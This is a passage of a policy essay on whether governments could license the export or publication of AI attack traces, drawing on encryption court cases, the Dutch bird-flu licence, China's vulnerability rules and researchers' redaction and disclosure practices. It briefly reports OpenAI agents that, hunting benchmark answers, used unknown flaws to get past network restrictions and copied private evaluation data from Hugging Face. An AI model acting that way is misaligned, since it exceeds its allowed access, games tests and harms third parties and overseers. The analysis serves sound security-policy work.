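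BIS issued a rule on remote access in November without waiting for the bill. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The rule, in force since 19 November, also removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the entry for model weights. The new licence requirement still applies to the transfer of chips. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), this requirement narrows the old position on cloud services but does not overturn it.

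The November rule does not settle whether using a model or receiving its answers counts as an export. With entry 4E091 gone, the control list now covers AI models less fully than it did on the day of the order.

### Speed, cost and the missing standard

The order showed how fast export law can work. Two models were offline within hours of Lutnick's letter, whereas the Wassenaar states took four years to amend the intrusion software rule and the United States took another four to adopt the amendment. Commerce could also cite two results by the end of June, a new classifier at Anthropic and the company's promise to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

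Acting quickly would be even more useful for a dangerous trace than for a model, because Anthropic could switch a model off and on again but nobody can recall a copied file. Officials would also know which organisations to send a letter to, since few hold traces from the strongest unreleased models.

Most of the people harmed by the June order had nothing to do with the jailbreak. Every customer lost access to both models, including security teams that were using them to find flaws in their own systems. Foreign governments and companies learned that the US government could cut them off without warning. Semafor reports frustration among European officials and other allies.

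The order also barred Anthropic's foreign staff from the models for two weeks, and Rozenshtein warned that they might include researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. A licence rule for traces would have the same weakness if it covered foreign employees from the start. An evaluation team often needs to read a trace to judge how dangerous it is, and some of its members will usually be foreign. Lutnick's second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, which suggests that the first could have done so too.

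Commerce never published the standard it applied, but Hoefer describes two it might have used. The first would control a model only if it lets an adversary do substantially more than other available tools allow. Anthropic's defence relied on this test, since weaker models could reproduce the Amazon findings. The second would control any model with a dangerous ability, whatever else is available. Hoefer sees a serious case for each. Controlling an ability everybody already has imposes burdens and denies an adversary little, but a government that waits for proof that an ability is new may act too late.

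Applied to trajectories, the first standard would leave most successful attack traces uncontrolled, because available models can easily reproduce them. The second would cover any trace of a successful attack, including those from exercises that students solve in class. It would also be much easier to administer, because officials would only have to check whether the attack worked, not track patches and rival models. Hoefer expects this ease to lead agencies to favor the broader standard for models, and an office with thousands of transcripts to read would have at least as much reason to favor it.

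Anthropic has since proposed a scale for jailbreaks that resembles the first standard. It rates a jailbreak by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Reviewers could apply almost the same criteria to a trace, but they would also have to consider whether users have installed a fix.

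## Whether a state can license the publication of research results

Under current US rules, anyone can avoid the licence requirement for an attack trace by posting the trace online. A control meant to keep traces from foreign attackers would therefore have to cover publication. Three governments have imposed similar controls. The United States required licences to post encryption programs in the 1990s, the Netherlands required one for a paper on bird flu in 2012, and China has restricted the publication of software flaws since 2021. In October 2026, China proposed controls on AI technology that would exempt whatever is already public.

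### Encryption code in the American courts

Encryption makes a message unreadable to anyone without the key. The US government controlled its export because foreign governments and criminals could use it to hide from American intelligence. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he called Snuffle. He had described it in an academic paper, in source code, and in English instructions that translated the code almost word for word. The State Department told him he needed a licence for all three. After he sued, it conceded that he could publish the paper without one, but it still required a licence for the code and the English instructions.

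The Commerce Department took over most encryption licensing at the end of 1996. Under its rules, posting an encryption program on a website that foreigners could reach counted as an export, and the usual exemptions for published software and fundamental research did not apply. Source code needed a licence on a disk but not in print. The State Department had earlier classed a floppy disk as a munition even though it held only code already printed in a book.

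In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one that requiring a licence to publish encryption source code violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The licence requirement was therefore a prior restraint, meaning that the government stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume prior restraints unconstitutional, but a licensing scheme can survive if it has three safeguards that the Supreme Court set out in a 1965 film censorship case.

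1. The restraint lasts only for a short, specified time.
2. A court can review the decision quickly.
3. The government has to go to court to suppress the material, and has to prove its case there.

The encryption rules fell far short. Officials had 90 days to decide on an application, but they could refer it to the President, who had no deadline. Internal appeals only had to finish within "a reasonable time", and no court could review the final decision. Licences depended on consistency with national security and foreign policy, which left officials free to decide almost anything.

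The government argued that it was regulating what source code does to a computer, not the ideas in the code. The majority answered that speech does not lose its protection just because it has some practical function. It pointed out that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this should not let the government license talking. The example now fits AI agents well, because an agent can turn an English description of an attack into working code. If text lost its protection by being executable, much ordinary technical writing would lose it too.

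Peter Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law in Ohio, brought a similar case. The Commerce Department let him export his textbook without a licence but not the encryption programs he wanted to post for his students. ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley* adds that he feared he could not accept foreign students in the class. The trial court ruled against him in N.D. Ohio's *Junger v. Daley* (1998) because the judge considered encryption code inherently functional. The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code. But it also held that courts should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's interest, and accepted that national security can sometimes outweigh speech.

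The government changed the rules before the courts finally decided either case. The Ninth Circuit had withdrawn its opinion to rehear Bernstein's case before a larger panel. In January 2000, Commerce began letting people post encryption source code without a licence if they told the government where to find it. The Sixth Circuit then sent Junger's case back to the trial court to decide whether he could still challenge the amended rules. A judge dismissed Bernstein's case in 2003 because the government no longer threatened to act against him.

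The fullest judicial argument against requiring a licence to publish code therefore comes from an opinion that is not binding. The *Junger* ruling is still binding, but only on federal courts in four states, and it did not decide whether the licence requirement was lawful. Neither court considered a scheme with all three safeguards.

### When code is more tool than speech

After the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that fought the encryption controls, argued that restricting access to AI models raises the same free-speech concerns as restricting encryption did, because software communicates knowledge as well as performing a function. EFF considers export controls especially suspect when a government imposes them without clear and fair standards. But it accepts that AI models raise new questions and that real cybersecurity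 risks may justify limited regulation.

EFF overstates how conclusive the 1990s cases were, but its argument is stronger for traces than for models. A trace is text that researchers publish so that others can check a result. Publishing one is much closer to what Bernstein wanted to do than selling access to a model is.

Judge Nelson gave the best reply in his *Bernstein* dissent. He argued that most people who obtain encryption code want to use it to encrypt messages, and very few want to read the code itself. In his view, exporting the code therefore mainly supplies a tool, even though professors sometimes use the same code to explain their ideas. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own work, but not that the whole scheme was invalid. Judge Bright, who voted with the majority, acknowledged Nelson's point that the code functions as a tool.

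This reply works better for exploits than it did for encryption. Bernstein had left an essential component out of the Snuffle code, so it could not encrypt anything, whereas a working exploit is ready to use. Encryption also mainly protects its user, and the *Bernstein* majority worried that controls could reduce everyone's privacy. But an exploit for an unpatched flaw acts on other people's machines without their consent.

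Another appeals court accepted a version of the tool argument in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). It agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order barring a hacker magazine from posting it, because the order was aimed at what the program did. But a judge had issued that order after a trial, and the magazine had never needed permission to publish. The case supports a ban on particular harmful code more strongly than it supports a licence requirement for a whole class of files.

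A court might treat the parts of a trace differently. The exploit and the delivery program (pieces 4 and 5 of the example file) are easiest to describe as tools. The model's reasoning (piece 2) is English prose about how something works, like Bernstein's paper and instructions. But Bernstein wrote those himself, and courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects text that a model wrote. An evaluator who selects a trace and publishes it as evidence for a finding still has a good claim to be speaking, as a newspaper does when it prints someone else's document.

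A large archive is harder to classify. Few people would read 100,000 traces, and many who downloaded them would want to train a model. If a court asked Judge Nelson's question about what most recipients want, the answer would then favour the government. But auditors also run programs over large archives to find faults in tests, so a court could not assume that everyone who processes the files in bulk is building an attack tool.

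An American university that publishes traces would probably have to rely on the same free-speech arguments as an AI company. Junger argued that the rules violated his academic freedom by restricting his exchange of software, and the American Association of University Professors supported him. The association summarises its brief as arguing that source code is most clearly protected when scholars use it to communicate with one another. But the Sixth Circuit ruled on source code in general and created no separate right for scholars.

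### The Dutch licence for a bird flu paper

In 2011, Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets have respiratory systems similar to ours, so the altered virus might also have spread easily between people. According to slides published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA, 2021), the debate that followed in the United States took the Dutch government by surprise, and officials saw an export licence as the only instrument available.

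CIDRAP News' *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012) reports that the Dutch health minister told parliament on 7 March that sending detailed information about the H5N1 virus outside the European Union required a permit. Fouchier planned to publish in the American journal *Science*. EU rules exempt technology that is already in the public domain, but an unpublished manuscript is not. The Dutch government could therefore treat publication as the export of unpublished technology. American rules generally do not treat publication this way.

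Fouchier relied on the separate exemption for basic scientific research. CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* reports that he described the study as basic research that also had practical benefits for monitoring the virus and developing vaccines and drugs. That description may have weakened his case, since the exemption covers only work not mainly directed at a practical aim. The government replied that the exemption did not apply. Fouchier vowed never to apply for a permit to publish in a journal, because he did not want to set a precedent.

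He applied under protest within weeks and received the licence in April 2012. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) notes that he could have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000 for publishing without one.

Erasmus then challenged the requirement in court and lost in September 2013. CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* gives two of the court's reasons: exceptions had to be read strictly, or the regulations would lose their effect, and scientists had no right to decide whether their own work was basic research. The second reason is sensible, since any applicant could otherwise claim the exemption. But it also gives licensing officials great power over science unless the law defines basic research clearly.

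An appeals court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling in mid-2015 without deciding who was right about the exemption. It held that the lower court should never have taken up the case, because Fouchier's team had applied for a licence and received it. By complying, the scientists had lost their chance to challenge the rule in court. Charatsis, in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*, describes the exemption as contentious in both Europe and the United States.

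The Dutch position could already require an evaluator in Rotterdam to get a licence before posting an unpublished trajectory in which an agent explains how it built an exploit. The evaluator would probably have a weaker claim to basic research than Fouchier had. Because the EU list doesn't cover the exploit itself, a Dutch official applying this reasoning could delay the explanation while the exploit went online.

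The two cases also differ in scale. Dutch officials had one manuscript to consider, from a team they could telephone, and they decided within weeks, whereas a single evaluation can produce thousands of trajectories. Nobody could use the bird flu paper without a laboratory and considerable skill, but an attacker could run a published exploit the same day. A check before publication could therefore prevent more harm with a dangerous trajectory than with the paper, but officials would have far more trouble finding that trajectory among thousands.

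### China's rules on software flaws

China regulates the material in an attack trace more directly. Its Provisions on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities, which took effect on 1 September 2021, apply to companies that make or operate networked products and to anyone who finds or publishes flaws in them.

A researcher generally may not publish a flaw before the maker of the product has provided a fix. To publish earlier, the researcher and the maker must agree that it is necessary, and the researcher must report to the authorities, who assess the case before publication. The rules also prohibit publishing details of flaws in systems that network operators are using, and publishing or supplying programs made specially to exploit flaws for harmful purposes. Researchers may not give unpublished information about a flaw to any foreign person or organisation except the maker.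 Makers must report flaws in their own products to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them.

Suppose an agent being evaluated in Shanghai finds an unknown flaw in a browser made in Oslo and builds an exploit for it. The evaluators could report the flaw to the Norwegian company, but they could not send the unpublished details to the UK AI Security Institute. They would normally have to wait for a fix before publishing those details. Even then, releasing the exploit might be illegal if officials regarded it as a tool for attacks.

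The requirement to wait for a fix is the most useful part of these rules, because it restricts a trace only while the trace is most dangerous. The obligation to report flaws to the government creates a different danger, because the reports may reach state hackers. *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, found that the industry ministry shares the reports with bodies whose partners include part of the Ministry of State Security, which conducts hacking operations abroad. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2022* concluded that Chinese state hackers' increased use of zero-day exploits probably reflected the first full year of the rules.

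The evidence about access to the reports is stronger than the evidence about attacks, because Microsoft's conclusion is based largely on timing. The hackers could have found or bought more exploits for other reasons. Neither study shows whether the limits on publication kept exploits from criminals.

The rules have also put pressure on researchers who report flaws abroad. In late 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging program, to the American foundation that maintains it. The industry ministry suspended an information-sharing partnership with the company for six months because the company had not told the ministry promptly. The foundation needed the report to write a fix, so punishing the company risked discouraging disclosure that protects users. China's rules let the government obtain information about flaws without even the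 bargaining over export permission that Thomas Dullien had feared.

### China's 2026 draft

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry (2026) proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. Xie and Huang (2026), in *Commerce Ministry Explains Revision of the Export Technology Catalogue*, report that the draft would ban exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and would require a licence to export technology for finding vulnerabilities with AI's help. The ministry told them that the malicious-code technology could help attackers hit critical infrastructure or get past national defences.

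The draft does not cover technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. This exemption is narrower than the American one because it does not expressly cover first publication. Xie and Huang report that open-sourcing a listed AI technology would qualify for an automatic licence, which officials would issue almost as soon as the exporter applied. China would thus treat the first release as an export but usually allow it at once. Banned technology presumably could not be released this way, since no licence would be available.

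The exemption for models that anyone can already download would remove some of the most capable Chinese models from control. Rong (2026), in *No Getting Away Now: China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, explains that a model would need a licence if it has at least two trillion parameters, took at least 10²⁶ operations to train or ranks among the world's ten most capable. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max exceed the parameter limit, but their open versions would be exempt, while an unpublished model of the same size would need a licence.

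The draft seems aimed more at companies that transfer technology abroad than at researchers who publish it. Rong links it to Manus, an AI agent company that developed its product in China, moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta before Beijing blocked the deal. While the draft is pending, exporters have to register sales of intellectual property, licences for foreign use and changes to foreign ownership. On the form, they must state the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price, little of which someone posting a trace on a public website could provide.

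The draft is also looser in other ways than the June order in the United States was. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that foreigners could still use restricted models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. They could therefore ask a Chinese model to attack a test system and keep the trace, although the Chinese company might need a licence to install the model on foreign users' computers.

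The draft's short descriptions leave it unclear whether a trace would count as technology for generating malicious code. One trace of a successful attack is mainly a record of a result. A collection that a laboratory assembled to train an exploit-writing model fits the description better. Even if the draft covered such a collection, the exemption would end the control once the collection became public, so the draft offers no way to contain a trace after a leak. This limit is realistic, because a licence cannot prevent spread that has already happened, and Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) describes the aim as preventing improper spread.

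### What would survive in the United States

An American rule would have the best chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge if it covered only working exploits for flaws that most users have not yet patched. The argument that code is a tool is strongest for these exploits, and the danger is immediate. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court suggested that the government could stop a newspaper from publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. An exploit for an unpatched flaw is similarly specific and dangerous for a limited time, while a general account of how agents attack computers is not.

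The rule would be much harder to defend if it also covered the model's reasoning. The government would be restricting explanations because of what they explain, and a court would probably require it to prove that it had a compelling reason and no less restrictive way to act. Many traces can be regenerated at low cost, which would weaken the government's case except where a trace contains an exploit that nobody else can yet build.

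The licensing procedure would also have to change. Officials would have to decide by a short deadline, and the evaluator could publish after that unless the government had gone to court. The government would have to show that the exploit worked and that many machines were still exposed. The restriction would have to end when enough users had installed a fix, or on a fixed date if the software's maker never produced one. Congress would probably have to write these terms, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts export decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of federal agencies.

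Evaluators would have to screen their own records and submit only those that might meet the definition, to keep the number of cases manageable. They would also have to give the government a working exploit to ask permission, so the law should forbid officials to pass it to intelligence agencies. Without that ban, the United States would repeat the most troubling feature of China's rules.

Even this version might fail. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government argued that publication would harm national security. A judge might well find a working exploit more dangerous than a history, but the government would have to prove the danger in each case.

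### What would survive in the European Union

European law has no comparable presumption against licensing publication. The European Convention on Human Rights allows governments to restrict expression if the restriction has a clear legal basis and is necessary for an aim such as national security or preventing crime. The European Court of Human Rights accepts that governments can sometimes restrict material before it is published, but examines such restrictions with particular care. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects academic freedom and requires any limit on it to be proportionate. A temporary delay in publishing a dangerous exploit could meet these tests much more easily than a licence requirement for all trajectories.

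The EU would first have to list the exploit. A member state could add it to a national list on public security grounds without waiting for the Wassenaar states to agree. But most listed items move freely within the EU, so an evaluator in a strict country could send the file to a partner in a lenient one, who could publish it. An EU-wide rule would prevent this.

The text would also have to settle the dispute that the Dutch courts left open, by stating whether a first publication counts as an export and whether an offensive evaluation can be basic research. Researchers would need a deadline for the licensing decision and a quick appeal to a court. They should keep the right to appeal even after receiving a licence, because Fouchier's team complied with the requirement and so lost its chance to challenge it in court.

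## Narrower controls and alternatives to licensing

Even if courts upheld a licence requirement, it would cover few traces, and researchers would still have to decide what to do with the rest. They can delay a release, edit it, restrict who can read it or tell a government first. Several teams have recently used these measures, so there is some evidence about the drawbacks of each and how it fails.

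### What researchers release now

*Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) audits 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that present AI agents for penetration testing. Of these, 21 (39%) have published code, and another 6 (11%) include the offensive prompts without the full code. Only 4 (7%) state that the code was withheld or access to it restricted for security reasons. The other 23 don't mention release.

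Of the papers, 57% acknowledge that the agent could be misused, but only 15% report a concrete countermeasure, such as restricted access or advice on defending specifically against AI attackers. Counting general advice, such as hardening systems, raises the figure to 33%. By contrast, 91% describe precautions that protect the experiment itself, such as a sandbox. Papers that released code or prompts were more likely to acknowledge misuse than the rest (70% versus 44%), so the lack of any mention of a release is poor evidence of caution.

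These figures describe agents, not records of their runs. Happe and Cito excluded benchmarks and capability evaluations and did not count traces. The lack of countermeasures may also matter less for traces than for agents. Only one of the 54 papers reported a new vulnerability, and most agents carried out well-known attacks that an attacker could cheaply record again. An agent, however, can be pointed at a new target, and it improves whenever it is given a better model.

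Conferences could demand more from authors. Six leading security conferences had ethics rules for 2026, and all six reserve the right to reject papers that break them. USENIX Security requires authors to describe their mitigations or list the risks that remain. Happe and Cito doubt that such rules will change much, because authors can satisfy most of them by writing more about possible harms. They want conferences to ask what authors released and on what conditions. That would take little effort, but it would not apply to AI companies that publish evaluations on their own websites.

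Two teams that found unpatched flaws in 2026 were more careful. The *MobileCybench* team found 23 previously unreported flaws while testing agents on 13 Android apps. It released the test software, the apps and 495 automated checks, along with vulnerable and repaired versions for five flaws that were already public. It withheld the agents' exploits and run logs, and plans to add the remaining flaws to the benchmark as fixes are released.

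In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested agents on five private software environments. Some contained real flaws that the researchers had reported but the makers had not yet patched. The team withheld the environments, exploit instructions, patches, raw trajectories and types of flaw. It published anonymised results and the scripts that analyse them, so readers can recompute the tables, but they cannot rerun the tests or see what an agent did unless the team grants them access.

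Both teams withheld their trajectories, but anyone can run *MobileCybench* with a new agent. This makes the benchmark useful to other evaluators but limits the value of withholding trajectories, since an attacker can target the same apps. The agents also tended to find the same flaws. All five found the same 4 of the 19 flaws that the team could match to successful attacks, and three flaws accounted for 57 of the 124 successful runs. An attacker with another agent could probably rediscover those three. Withholding trajectories better protects flaws that only one agent found.

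### Waiting until users have a fix

Security researchers have long delayed publishing flaws until the maker can repair them. For a trace, the procedure would have four steps.

1. The evaluator searches its successful runs for flaws in real products. It sends each maker the part of the trace needed to reproduce the attack.
2. It publishes the score and a description of the test, but keeps the trace private.
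3. When the maker produces a fix, the evaluator tries the attack again on the repaired product.
4. It releases the trace once users have had time to install the fix. If the maker never responds, it releases a redacted version on a date it set in advance.

Withholding traces until a flaw is patched denies attackers a ready-made exploit while users have no defence, but the evaluator does not control how long that takes. When the *MobileCybench* paper appeared, maintainers had confirmed 12 of the 23 flaws and patched 7, so a strict rule would have kept the traces for the other 16 private. Waits may grow as more flaws are reported. Mozilla credited Claude Mythos Preview with finding 271 flaws in a single Firefox release, whereas in 2025 Mozilla had shipped only 20 to 30 security fixes a month. Bug bounty platforms report that submissions have more than doubled since early 2026, and some programmes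 have paused payments.

The third step matters because the first fix may be incomplete. Heldt and colleagues had AI agents repair software and tested the repairs. After a defending agent had stopped the original exploit, at least one other exploit succeeded in 92 of 524 test intervals. In a related contest, an attacking agent that could read the defender's patch won 115 of 117 rounds. Some of those wins came from repairs that broke the software, and many of the 524 intervals involved unfinished work. Professional maintainers would presumably do better. Still, before releasing a trace, an evaluator should test whether an agent given the trace can get past the patch.

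### Removing the dangerous passages

Redaction lets an evaluator publish part of a trace immediately. The evaluator's staff delete the exploit, the delivery program, passwords and people's names, and mark each gap so that readers can still follow the order of events. They can use a model for the first pass, but a person should check the result, because an agent may repeat a password in a comment hundreds of lines later.

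An editor who removes only the exploit code from a trajectory may still give the attack away. If the remaining text explains which protection the agent defeated and how, a capable agent could probably rebuild a short exploit. Removing that explanation too would be safer, but auditors would then learn less about how the agent worked.

An editor can also remove too much, especially if the developer has the final say. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR saw extensive internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. The case was not about hacking, but it shows how redaction works when an evaluator depends on a developer for access.

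METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and to state whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Evaluators of hacking ability could demand the same terms, but these have limits because METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

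A public version can also mislead readers about the conclusion. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2", but the private version added that the company might plausibly exceed that factor. The public learned of this difference because an outsider had read both versions. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

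Redactions were less of a problem in METR's earlier work. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions beyond what it notes in the text. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted report and assessed what the company had removed from the public version. An outside reviewer could also read unredacted traces and certify that each deletion hides an attack rather than an embarrassing result.

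That reader still has to be trusted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions in the November assessment but accepted them in order to get it. He also urged Congress to subpoena the full report. A legislature could also subpoena the traces behind a disputed safety claim and review them without making them public.

### Locked archives and vetted readers

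An evaluator can encrypt an archive of traces and print the password beside the download link. This helps keep the traces out of search results and automatically collected training data. Heldt and colleagues worry about traces entering training data because a future model trained on the solutions can recall them instead of solving the task. The encryption does not stop an attacker, who can type the password.

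Encryption can also enforce a delay. The evaluator publishes the encrypted archive now and the key once users have installed the relevant fixes, and readers can then be sure that nobody altered the traces in the meantime. But if the key leaks early, the evaluator cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded. Keeping the archive private and publishing only its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, would be safer. Anyone who later receives the archive can recompute the hash, which will differ if even one character has changed.

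A gated archive stays on a controlled system, and its operator decides who may read it. METR (2026) describes the controls it uses for confidential material from developers. It sorts information into six levels and lets only authorised researchers see a model's transcripts. Staff refer to unreleased models by codenames. Most services accept logins only from approved devices. METR also uses automated monitoring to detect unusual access, and it commissions or conducts security tests at least once a year.

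A small university group could hardly afford all this. Several groups could share one archive, but a shared archive would be more valuable to a thief. Heldt and colleagues recount that in July 2026, OpenAI agents looking for benchmark answers broke into servers at Hugging Face and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Anyone running an archive of attack traces would therefore have to protect it from the agents under test as well as from people.

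Readers would apply to the archive with proof of identity and a stated purpose, and agree not to share the traces or train a model on them. They would read the files on the operator's computers, which would record what they opened. Vetting suits the risk better than a nationality rule because it would exclude a domestic criminal and could admit a foreign auditor. But a dishonest reader could photograph the screen, and the operator might be unable to enforce the agreement abroad.

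Developers already vet people who want to use their models for security work. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to limit the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers at first. Access to a model does not always replace access to traces, because a vetted researcher may be unable to regenerate a trace that an evaluator made with the safeguards off. The *MobileCybench* team had Anthropic's approval for cybersecurity work, yet Claude Opus 4.8 refused in 25.0% of its runs and Claude Opus 5 in 42.4%.

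Gatekeepers can also favour insiders. Happe and Cito warn that any scheme that gives only some people access to security capabilities raises questions of fairness. A developer may least want to admit its independent critics, who have the most reason to read its traces. Someone other than the developer should decide who gets access, and the archive should publish how many applications it refuses. American evaluators would also face a legal burden, because a restricted archive would probably not count as published under the export rules.

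### Publishing a sample

A separate risk of bulk releases is that attackers will train a model on them. An evaluator can reduce this risk by publishing a sample and keeping the rest private. An outside auditor should choose the sample at random so that the evaluator can't leave out embarrassing runs.

This looks feasible because the audit that Mohl and colleagues describe needs only about 75 transcripts, fewer than the 486 that the CTF-Dojo team trained on.

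But samples from different evaluators add up. Seven evaluators who each published 75 successful traces would together release 525 without any of them exceeding its own limit. A limit makes most sense for an unreleased model with a clear lead, and only until an available model catches up.

### Telling a government first

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods, the exact dates of discovery and the names of the affected algorithms. They did publish a remedy, moving to newer encryption standards based on different mathematics. Both plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years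 earlier than they had intended.

Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described one attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The company published these attacks but withheld information when the internet was exposed, which is roughly the distinction that matters most for attack traces.

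Telling a government first makes sense when no single company can repair the flaw. A broken algorithm is one example, because everyone who relies on it has to replace it, and that takes far longer than installing a patch. For a flaw in one product, the maker should hear first, because officials cannot write the fix. Officials may also want to keep the flaw for their own spies, so any rule that requires telling a government first needs a deadline for telling defenders. The two companies gave no date for publishing their methods.

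The December announcement also shows how secrecy harms the public. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that two American notices of 2 December seemed to disagree. Three agencies jointly found no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency, in its own notice, called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets. The Rupture Brief objects that two companies and the officials they consult are becoming the only people who know where the internet's cryptography fails.

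Outsiders could not test the findings either. A cryptographer's blog post, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), explains that the HAWK attack was easy to test because the researchers could share the code and let anyone confirm that it recovered keys and forged signatures. A company that wants to keep its method secret could offer a weaker test, in which an outsider supplies a public key and a message and the company returns a forged signature. This would prove the attack worked without revealing how, although it would reveal which algorithm was broken.

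Something similar is possible for software. The checks in *MobileCybench* replay an exploit and report which security property it violated, for example by letting an app change a phone's recorded location without permission. A trusted third party could run a secret exploit through checks like these and publish only the result.

It is unclear how long secrecy protects anyone. The companies themselves pointed out that other countries also have research labs, and both companies made their discoveries within a few months.

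### The narrowest licence rule worth defending

All these measures are voluntary, so a careless or hostile holder can ignore them. A supporter of licensing could therefore argue for a small rule that enforces them with penalties.

Industry guidance offers only part of a definition. The Frontier Model Forum, a group of leading AI developers, has compared its members' thresholds for dangerous hacking ability. Nearly all treat the discovery of zero-day exploits as a major warning sign, but the thresholds otherwise differ. Amazon's, for example, is based on whether a model adds anything to publicly available research and tools, while one of Meta's is based on whether it can break into a well-protected corporate network. The Forum's technical safeguards are meant to stop people from getting harmful help from a model, and they cannot stop somebody who already has the trace from using it.

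A workable rule might have four parts. The numbers are illustrative.

1. Exploits. A holder needs a licence to send abroad a working exploit for a real product, or enough of a trace to rebuild one, until 90 days after a fix becomes available. If no fix appears, the control ends a year after the holder reported the flaw.
2. Bulk traces. A holder needs a licence to send abroad more than 200 successful attack traces in a year from a model that the public cannot use. The control ends after a year, or earlier if the model is released or an open-weight model performs as well on the same tests.
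3. Recipients. The licence names the organisations that may receive the files, and one licence can cover all the partners in a project. The holder's own foreign staff need no licence. Posting a covered file publicly counts as sending it abroad, but officials must decide quickly and go to court if they want to stop it.
4. Exclusions. No licence is needed to report a flaw to someone who can help to repair it, to respond to an incident, or to let a registered evaluator check or repeat a result. The evaluator must control access to the files and may not train a model on them. All three exclusions cover software as well as explanations.

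The limit of 200 traces would allow an audit but is less than half the number CTF-Dojo used. The exclusion for evaluators fills the largest gap in the existing exclusion for vulnerability disclosure, which covers only people responsible for repairs. The new exclusion's weakness is its register, because a front company could register as an evaluator if joining is easy, and small independent groups will be left out if it is hard.

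Most logs would need no licence. AISI's 6,390 transcripts, for instance, record exercises attempted by models that were already public. The institute could clear the whole batch without reading it, because it knows the targets and the models. This shortcut fails when an agent attacks something other than its target. The OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident used previously unknown flaws to get past their network restrictions, so their logs could contain exploits no one had planned for. Evaluators would need network monitoring to identify which runs to read.

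Prompts would never need a licence, unless somebody had pasted a working exploit into one.

The rule would exclude attack traces from exercises and from attacks on flaws that makers fixed long ago. It would cover the *MobileCybench* logs that contain exploits for unpatched apps, although the team could still send them to the apps' maintainers or to a registered evaluator. The 23 successful runs on Zero Energy would fall far below the bulk limit. The first part of the rule would still cover any of those runs that contained an exploit for an unpatched commercial product, but no part would cover a run that contained only a new technique. Supporters could add new techniques to the rule, but officials would struggle to tell which ones were new, and they would be licensing explanations, which American courts protect more strongly than tools.

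The rule would also miss a trace that contains a real organisation's leaked password, a problem that redaction and privacy law suit better.

The rule would have changed almost nothing for the two careful teams of 2026, because both had already withheld the files it covers. Its benefit depends on how many holders would otherwise release such files, and the survey of 54 papers does not provide that number because it did not count traces. The bulk provision is harder to defend than the exploit provision because it restricts far more explanatory text and the danger it addresses is less certain.

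### The options compared

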